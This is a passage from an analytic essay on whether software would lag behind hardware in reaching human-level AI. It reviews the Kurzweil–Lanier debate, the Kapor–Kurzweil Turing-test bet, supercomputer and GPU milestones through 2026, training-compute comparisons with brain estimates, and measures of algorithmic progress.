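As for software getting worse, Kurzweil invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. Programs responded slowly because users kept asking for more functions, and if users had been willing to do without new ones, faster chips would soon have removed the delays. He compared speech recognition packages from 1985 and 2001:

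| | 1985 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | No | Yes |
| Time to train it to a user's voice | Three hours | Five minutes |

The product had improved, but the comparison does not separate gains in software from gains in hardware. Multiplying the hundredfold drop in price by the hundredfold increase in vocabulary gives a crude improvement of 10,000 times. Hardware doubling every 12 to 18 months would have improved between 1,600 and 65,000 times over the same 16 years, so faster chips could account for much of the gain. Lanier had also already granted that speech recognition was better.

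Kurzweil also gave a growth rate for software, which the rest of the debate lacked. He had been programming for forty years, and his teams of three or four people could now do in a few months what 25 years earlier would have taken a dozen or more people a year or more. From this he estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, compared with every year for the price-performance of processors.

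The arithmetic is roughly right. If "a few months" means three, the work fell from about 144 person-months to about 10, so productivity doubled nearly four times in 25 years, or about once every six and a half years. But these figures are one employer's recollection of projects he chose himself. They also support Lanier more than Kurzweil acknowledged, because at these rates hardware would improve a thousandfold in ten years while programmers became about three times as productive. By 2030, programmers would be less than 30 times as productive as in 2001, so hand-written software would keep falling further behind.

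Kurzweil's forecast relied on neural networks and other methods that organise themselves in response to data, rather than on hand-written software. Programmers used these methods in his own field, pattern recognition. The resulting systems could behave in subtle ways that their designers had not predicted, and they could become more complex without the brittleness of explicit rules. He warned that these methods were not an easy short cut, and his forecast still depended on learning from the brain how to arrange them.

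Kurzweil's appeal to learned systems was his best argument, because it addressed the cause of brittleness. A system that learns from examples does not need a programmer to foresee every case. Lanier's complaints mostly concerned conventional programs such as operating systems and office software, so they gave little evidence of how well learned systems would scale. In 2001, though, Kurzweil could point to learned systems only for fairly narrow tasks such as recognising speech.

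He also replied that there must be algorithms that scale well enough for human intelligence, because the brain thinks in real time even though the connections between its neurons work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits. This is a sound argument against Lanier's fear that the problem might be insoluble, but it doesn't help predict how long people will take to find those algorithms.

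### Knowledge, structure and scale

Two years before Lanier's essay, Włodzisław Duch had made a more technical case that speed was not enough. In the exchange that began with Hanson's commentary, he listed problems that AI researchers had not solved:

- how to represent complex knowledge, and time and space
- how to build a store of common sense, as the CYC project was trying to do
- how to get intelligence from behaviour and from having a body, the aim of a robot project called Cog

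He wrote that finding the right structure for a program was relatively simple in chess, where searching through possible moves was enough, but much harder in Go and harder still in everyday thinking.

Duch did not think that simulating the brain would be an easy solution. Researchers could simulate a few neurons well or many crudely, but the crude ones could not do the same job. Many of the brain's connections were still unknown, as were the functions of the structures they joined.

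Moravec replied that scale mattered much more than most AI researchers thought. Besides comparing mice and people, he pointed to the robots around him. In the 1980s they could not reliably cross a room, and by 1998 they were driving across the country with the processing power of an insect. He took this as evidence that processing power determined how fast the field progressed. But the robots' programs had changed along with their processors, so the example is also compatible with Duch's view.

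Even with fast chips, software may be delayed while people collect the knowledge it needs, as Hanson's point about knowledge-limited fields implied. Gaining experience may take time too. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, later doubted that there would be human-level robots by 2029, partly because a robot might not have enough time to develop the intelligence of an adult. He also knew of no very large project that was tackling all the difficult problems together. One candidate, Robot Companions, was shortlisted for a ten-year European research programme but did not get funding. Faster chips could shorten the time a robot spends learning from reading or simulation, but they would help less with learning to handle real objects, because they can't speed up physical events.

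### The bet on 2029

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, the date Kurzweil had forecast for the software. In this test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the winner's chosen charity gets the money.

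Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, argued that people learn mainly from having bodies, senses and emotions. He said most of this knowledge is tacit, or never written down, so a machine could not get it by reading. He thought a computer that had scanned a whole library might become a kind of idiot savant, but a smart judge would easily expose it. In his statement for the same bet, Kurzweil agreed that software was a "more difficult" challenge than hardware. He expected brain research to supply the methods. The machine would then need an education, as a child does, but could complete it much faster.

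The rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are demanding. Three judges each interview the computer and three human volunteers by text message, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial, and a session includes at least three trials. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

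The second condition is stricter than it looks, because even a computer that the judges could not tell from the people would sometimes rank near the bottom by chance. The foundation also does not have to run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029, so Kurzweil cannot count on repeated attempts.

The bet makes a software forecast testable, unlike most in this debate, but the result depends on the judges. Lanier had argued in his manifesto that a computer can also pass the Turing test if people lower their standards. He thought they were already doing so, for example by borrowing unneeded money to improve the credit ratings that simple programs calculated. Long interviews by judges who are trying to identify the machine are a sensible protection against this.

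Short Turing tests give much less protection against dubious claims of a pass. In 2014 some people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, but Kurzweil was not impressed and published his own conversation with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. This result counts against Kapor's view, since GPT-4.5 had learned mostly from text. But ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23% in the same study, slightly above the 21% of GPT-4o, a far more capable model that was not given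 the persona instructions. A five-minute conversation seems to test how humanlike a program's manner is at least as much as its intelligence.

Longer conversations have been harder for machines. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model, GPT-4, for a person. But much stronger models had replaced GPT-4 long before the end of 2026.

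The bet runs until the end of 2029. Neither man appears to have conceded, and the foundation does not appear to have run an official session. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), Kurzweil said he had always expected about five years of disagreement over whether machines were passing the Turing test. He thought this period had begun and that everyone would accept the result by 2029. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85% chance of winning.

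### Hardware had a price curve and software had none

Sandberg ended his 1998 comments on Moravec's paper with the question "How much do algorithms matter?" Moravec answered several of his other points, but not that one. The question would have been hard to answer with a number. Anyone could look up a computer's price, speed and release date and plot the results, but nobody had a comparable record of how close programs were to human intelligence.

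Bostrom acknowledged in August 2000 that software progress was harder to quantify than hardware progress. In their 2008 study, he and Sandberg wrote that whole brain emulation had the advantage of a well-defined goal, whereas AI in general had no clear measure of how far researchers were from success.

To extrapolate a date, a forecaster needs a quantity measured over time, its growth rate, and the value it has to reach. The hardware forecasts had all three, although people disagreed about the last. Kurzweil's estimate of software productivity provided a rough version of the first two, but nobody knew how much programming a human-level AI would take. If software productivity doubles every six years, a thousandfold error in the size of that job moves the date by 60 years, compared with ten years for the same error in the estimate of the brain's computing power if hardware doubles in power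 every year.

Other possible measures had the same gap. Chess ratings tracked only one skill. Kurzweil reported in his 2005 book, which AI Impacts quotes, that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year, but those figures measure the raw material for the software, not the software itself. Counting the tasks that AI had mastered might have been better, though Kurzweil complained that people stopped calling a task AI as soon as a computer could do it, so the list of unsolved problems never seemed to get shorter.

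In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2000), Lanier suggested that Kurzweil might be drawing his trend through arbitrarily chosen milestones. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines to his charts only made the exponential trend clearer. He was right about computers, because each point on those charts is a machine with a known price and speed. Software had no equivalent data points, so neither man could settle the question by collecting more data.

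The lags that people proposed were therefore judgements. Kurzweil proposed ten years, and Bostrom's low brain estimate implied four to eight. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on Moravec's paper, thought the lag might already have begun. He guessed that reprogrammable chips could give an affordable general-purpose machine the power of Deep Blue, which would leave human-level AI as "merely" a matter of programming. By Moravec's figures, such a machine would have had only about a thirtieth of the brain's computing power. None of them could have calculated how likely their estimates were to be wrong by ten years or by fifty.

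### What a long lag would lead to

Lanier humorously imagined that a long lag would create full employment. If hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, almost every living person would be needed to maintain the computers. He called this "a planet of helpdesks". He also suggested that even advanced nanobots might run Linux.

In their 2010 paper on a software-limited singularity, Shulman and Sandberg argued that if software lagged behind hardware, the first program to match human abilities would arrive when powerful computers were already cheap and plentiful. Its owners could immediately make many copies or run it faster. If hardware were the bottleneck instead, the first such program might need one of the most expensive machines in the world, and everyone else would have some years to adjust while prices fell.

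The size of the surplus follows from the price trend. The table shows how many human-equivalent computers the price of one at the beginning of the lag would buy at the end.

| Length of the lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Tenfold every 6.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 100 | 37 |
| 20 years | 1 million | 10,000 | 1,300 |
| 30 years | 1 billion | 1 million | 49,000 |

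On Kurzweil's schedule, human-equivalent hardware would cost $1,000 in 2020 and the software would follow in 2030. If computing power per dollar doubled every year in between, $1 million would buy enough hardware in 2030 to run a million copies of the program. Alternatively, if the program's work could be divided among many processors, its owners could run it 100 times as fast, so that it did ten years of thinking in about five weeks.

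If Lanier was right that software would lag behind hardware, people would have longer to prepare for AI, but the change could be much more abrupt when it came. The argument for a long lag therefore supports forecasts that AI would arrive late, but not forecasts that it would arrive gradually.

The surplus might be much smaller in practice. The table assumes that the first program is efficient enough to run on human-equivalent hardware. Moravec had argued that powerful machines let researchers succeed with clumsy methods. If he was right, the first program might need a thousand times as much computing power as the brain, and a ten-year lag with annual doublings would leave almost nothing spare until someone made the program more efficient. Software might also improve in small steps, with useful but limited programs spreading for years before one matched a person at everything. In that case,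 much of the cheap hardware would already be running them.

Extra copies would not speed up every kind of work equally, either. Like extra researchers, they would sometimes have to wait for one experiment's result before starting the next.

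## What happened to computers and AI software after the forecasts

By 2026 the fastest supercomputers had passed all the estimates of the brain's computing power that Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom used for their main forecast dates. Hardware costing $1,000 had reached the lowest of those estimates, but only in low-precision arithmetic. AI software had improved greatly, mainly because companies trained very large neural networks. Most of the forecasts had left out the computation needed for training.

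### Supercomputers

The Top500 project ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on the Linpack benchmark, which requires solving a huge set of equations. The scores count double-precision operations, meaning arithmetic on 64-bit numbers.

IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second on the June 2005 TOP500 list, at 136.8 teraflops (TOP500, 2005). Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, passed 10¹⁵ on 26 May 2008, according to *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*. Another hundredfold increase took ten years. Summit, an American machine, reached 122.3 petaflops in 2018 and overtook China's Sunway TaihuLight, which had led the list for two years at 93 petaflops, according to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018). Japan's Fugaku exceeded 415 petaflops in 2020, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Who's the baddest supercomputer?*.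 Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, then became the first machine on the list above 10¹⁸, at 1.102 exaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022).

| Speed in double precision (FLOPS) | Whose brain estimate | First listed machine to pass it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec; Bostrom's low figure | Blue Gene/L | June 2005 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith | Roadrunner | May 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's high figure, rounded | Summit | June 2018 |
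| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's high figure, unrounded | Fugaku | 2020 |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4 | Frontier | June 2022 |

Bostrom had assumed that supercomputers would double in speed every 12 to 18 months. From December 1997, his starting point, to June 2022, the record speed rose about 730,000-fold, which is 19.5 doublings at an average of 15 months each. Kurzweil had expected a supercomputer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2010, but at the end of 2012 the fastest was still slightly slower than that.

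Growth has since slowed sharply. China's LineShine entered the list in first place in June 2026 at 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, 2026), so the latest doubling took four years. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), LineShine kept the lead in November with the same score, and the list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. The list covers only machines whose owners submit a result, so it may miss the largest computers that AI companies have built.

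The dates also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. AI programs can often use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a chip can do many more of these calculations per second. Frontier scored 6.86 exaflops on a test that mixes high and low precision, six times its double-precision score. Fugaku had already scored 2.004 exaflops on that test, so a computer reached 10¹⁸ calculations per second in mixed precision before Frontier did. Lower precision may well be the fairer comparison with a brain, since the estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed for the information in a synapse were 5 bits or less.

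The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, which involves moving more data than Linpack, gives much lower speeds. LineShine had the world's highest score on it in November 2026, at 22 petaflops, 1% of its Linpack score. That is just above Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ and well below Bostrom's 10¹⁷. Brain models also have to move a lot of data, so Linpack probably overstates how fast these machines could run them.

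### What $1,000 buys

In 2017 cheap hardware provided between 3 × 10⁸ and 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar, according to AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017). At the top of that range, $1,000 bought 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS, about a third of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card went on sale in early 2025 at a list price of $999. Nvidia rates it at about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations per second on 32-bit numbers and about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit figure includes operations that the chip can skip because they involve zeros, and without those it is about 9 × 10¹⁴. At list price, $1,000 bought a little over half of Moravec's 10¹⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and several times Moravec's figure in 4-bit arithmetic. The card reached Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ only in 4-bit arithmetic with the skipped operations counted, and it did not reach Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ at any precision. A working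 computer also needs a processor, memory and a power supply, which cost extra.

The price trend has since reversed. In October, Stockton (2026) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* that the card cost twice its list price, which halves all the figures above. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months. None of the forecasters had allowed for a period in which the same chip became more expensive.

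The $1,000 threshold was always demanding. A $1,000 machine that worked 40 hours a week for three years would cost 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than the value of the work it replaced. In April 2015, Grace calculated that renting a brain's worth of computing cost between $3 and $1 trillion an hour. The low figure came from Moravec's estimate, which she converted to 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS, and the high one from Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6. Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ gave $1,000 an hour.

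By Moravec's estimate, human-equivalent hardware became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Grace noted that if this estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It had not, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

AI Impacts made a more cautious calculation two years later. It defined human-level hardware as a computer that matches the brain and costs no more than a person, at about $100 an hour, which allows a budget of $2.6 million for a machine that runs nonstop for three years. This required 4 × 10⁹ to 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOPS per dollar. At an improvement of 16% a year, the arrival date fell between 14 years before the calculation and 41 years after it. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that the hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later.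 The result depended heavily on the slow rate of improvement. Prices had recently been falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the longer run.

### The computation needed for training

The brain estimates all describe run-time computation, the rate at which a finished brain or program performs operations. A program that learns from data also needs training computation, the total number of operations used to train it. People confusingly write "FLOPs" for both the rate and the total.

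A rough human equivalent is the total computation a brain does while a person grows up and learns. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, 30 years comes to:

10¹⁵ × 30 years × 31.6 million seconds per year = 9.5 × 10²³, or about 10²⁴ operations

Roadrunner would have needed 30 years to do that much computation, and Frontier would need about ten days. To finish the training in one year, a developer would need a machine 30 times as fast as the brain. That requires about five more doublings in speed, which would delay the forecast date by five to seven years at Bostrom's rates.

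Moravec foresaw in 1998 that developers would train programs on far larger machines than the ones that would run them, but he based his date for a $1,000 human-equivalent computer only on the computing power needed to run the programs.

Actual training runs have used well over 10²⁴ operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. This count includes the later stages of training as well as the initial learning from text. The table shows how many 30-year human lives that equals.

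| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Total over 30 years | Lives in a training run of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 10²³ | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | 10²⁴ | 100 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom, high) | 10²⁶ | 1 |

The comparison is rough. A person learns from far less text than a language model does, but starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and the 10²⁴ figure leaves out whatever evolution contributed.

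Anthropic's largest models may have used more. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the announcement, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out Fable and Mythos exceeding 10²⁶. He used 3 × 10²⁶ as an illustrative figure for Fable 5 and guessed 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model due to begin training in January 2027. He also had to lower his earlier guess for the Opus models, so outside estimates like these can easily be wrong by a factor of a few.

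Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. Nesov guessed that some Opus models use about 450 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token (short piece of text) they produce. At the usual two operations per parameter, a model of that size writing 100 tokens per second would need about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second. This is close to Moravec's estimate for the brain, probably by coincidence. A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses enough computation to run one copy at that speed for about 35,000 years.

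A company that completes such a training run in 100 days must therefore own or rent enough hardware to run about 100,000 copies of the trained model at once. The number is probably lower, since chips usually work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train one. Training creates this surplus of hardware even when software does not lag behind hardware, because the same machines can run the model as soon as they finish training it. Shulman and Sandberg had expected such a surplus only if software lagged far behind.

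### How fast the software improved

Around 2000, the closest thing the debate had to a measured growth rate for software was Kurzweil's recollection that his programmers' productivity doubled every six years. Researchers now measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same level of performance. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency by this measure was rising about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation required for a given result halves every four to five months, much faster than the price of hardware has ever fallen. Kurzweil's figure is a different quantity because it describes the productivity of programmers rather than the efficiency of their programs.

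Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion from the training figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thought the size of training runs was a poorer guide to progress than people outside the company had assumed, though computing power remained important for research.

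Many new algorithms help only in large training runs, so some of the software progress in a figure like "sixfold a year" depends on earlier progress in hardware, as Moravec had argued. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% of the computation in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers with small computers would have had little reason to adopt it.

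Other measures suggest that AI has been improving faster in recent years:

- The best score on a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.
- Three of four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models that reason at length before they answer. The researchers compared several possible curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to.
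- OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

None of these isolates the effect of better software, because spending more on training can also improve a model's score. The perplexity figures are further limited because they come from OpenAI's own computer code and exclude reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

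One likely cause of the acceleration is that AI now does part of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. This figure measures the amount of code, not its value. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up.

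Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that this share was too high. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that computing power then accounts for part of the gain. Allowing for this brought AI's share below 50%. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, which Anthropic redacted.

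Tadepalli's calculation used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

This is the kind of production function that Hanson had asked Moravec for in 1998. It also gives an answer to Hanson's puzzle about firing 99% of AI researchers and giving their computers to the rest. With labour cut by 99% and total computing power unchanged, progress would drop to about 8% of its former pace. Doubling the computing power with the same staff would speed progress up by 37%. However, the exponents are modelling assumptions, and nobody has measured them well enough to make these figures reliable.

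### AI compared with professionals in 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and measures how often judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

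That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. Even so, the best model fell short of the professional on nearly six in ten projects, so it was not yet human-equivalent software for this kind of work. The index covers only work that people can do at a computer, which leaves out the physical skills included in Moravec's forecast.

METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete on its own, judged by how long they take a skilled person. According to 53AI's bilingual copy of Anthropic's article, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. This was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. The same article describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

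These programs did not come from copying a brain. Engineers trained them with backpropagation, the method that Bostrom had doubted would scale.

### Yudkowsky's objection to brain-based dates

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the whole practice of predicting when AI will arrive from the amount of computation brains use. His main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated the training computation for transformative AI from several biological quantities, which she called anchors. These included the computation a brain does in a lifetime of learning, as in the 10²⁴ example above, and the computation done by evolution. She gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to train a brain-sized neural network with modern methods.

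Yudkowsky argued mainly that an AI would not work the way a brain does, so the amount of any resource a brain uses does not show how much an AI will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive from the date engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Until someone finds a method that works, nobody knows how much computation it requires. He was also suspicious of the forecasts because forecasters in every decade seemed to put human-level AI about thirty years ahead.

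Carl Shulman replied that computing power was still the best single thing to extrapolate. Progress in AI depends on computing power, researchers' effort and time. Computing power was the largest source of change, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. He cited experiments that ran old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones, and added that some software improvements had happened only because the hardware allowed them.

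Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI, thought this missed the point, because even a constant number of researchers keeps producing better algorithms. She asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware. Mark Xu, another participant, suggested that each algorithm improves with more computing power only over a certain range, beyond which it stalls and a newer algorithm takes over. On this view, progress can look as smooth as a hardware trend even though it needs a steady supply of new ideas.

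Both sides could claim support from chess figures given by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. His benchmark was Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship. With modern algorithms, a team could have won that year using about a fiftieth of the computation. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, it could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on computing. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But software looks far more important if the goal is the standard of play in 2015, because no practical amount of hardware would have raised the old programs to that level.

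They also disagreed about what Moravec had predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky had presented him as forecasting human-level AI for about 2010. Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He thought Yudkowsky had in mind a passage about the price of 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's estimate for the brain at the time. Moravec expected that speed to cost $10 million in a supercomputer shortly before 2010 and $1,000 in a personal computer by 2030. Christiano took the surrounding text to mean that Moravec expected AI to transform the world between those two dates. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book to check and found a forecast that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

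Christiano and Kokotajlo had the stronger argument, because the 2010 date in the passage refers to a supercomputer, not an intelligent program. Both hardware forecasts in the passage also came true early. At Roadrunner's price per FLOPS, 10¹³ FLOPS cost about $1 million in 2008, a tenth of the price in Moravec's forecast. In 2025, the RTX 5080 offered more than five times that speed for $999, though in 32-bit arithmetic.

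Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have moved his dates in 1998, after ten more years had made the earlier ones look less likely. The essayist Gwern Branwen defended the 1998 version, which gave a date only for cheap hardware, the 2020s, and held that serious research could begin once that hardware existed. Kosoy, however, pointed out that if Yudkowsky had described the 1988 analysis correctly, computers had passed Moravec's threshold in 2008, and there was still no human-level AI by 2021.

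Later evidence supports part of each position. Algorithms have improved so quickly that any fixed estimate of the computation AI needs goes out of date within a few years, as Yudkowsky's argument implies. But the methods that succeeded could use enormous amounts of computing power, which fits Shulman's position.

Cotra had tried to allow for better algorithms by estimating how much computation would be needed with the methods of 2020. According to Kokotajlo, who thought 10³⁵ operations would probably be enough, she gave that a 50% chance. If efficiency had risen sixfold every year since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ operations with 2020 methods, roughly 20,000 times fewer than 10³⁵. Kosoy doubted that such conversions are meaningful, because they assume that the results of 2020 methods would have kept improving with more computation.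 If those results would have stopped improving before they matched a 2026 training run, no amount of computation with 2020 methods is equivalent to that run.
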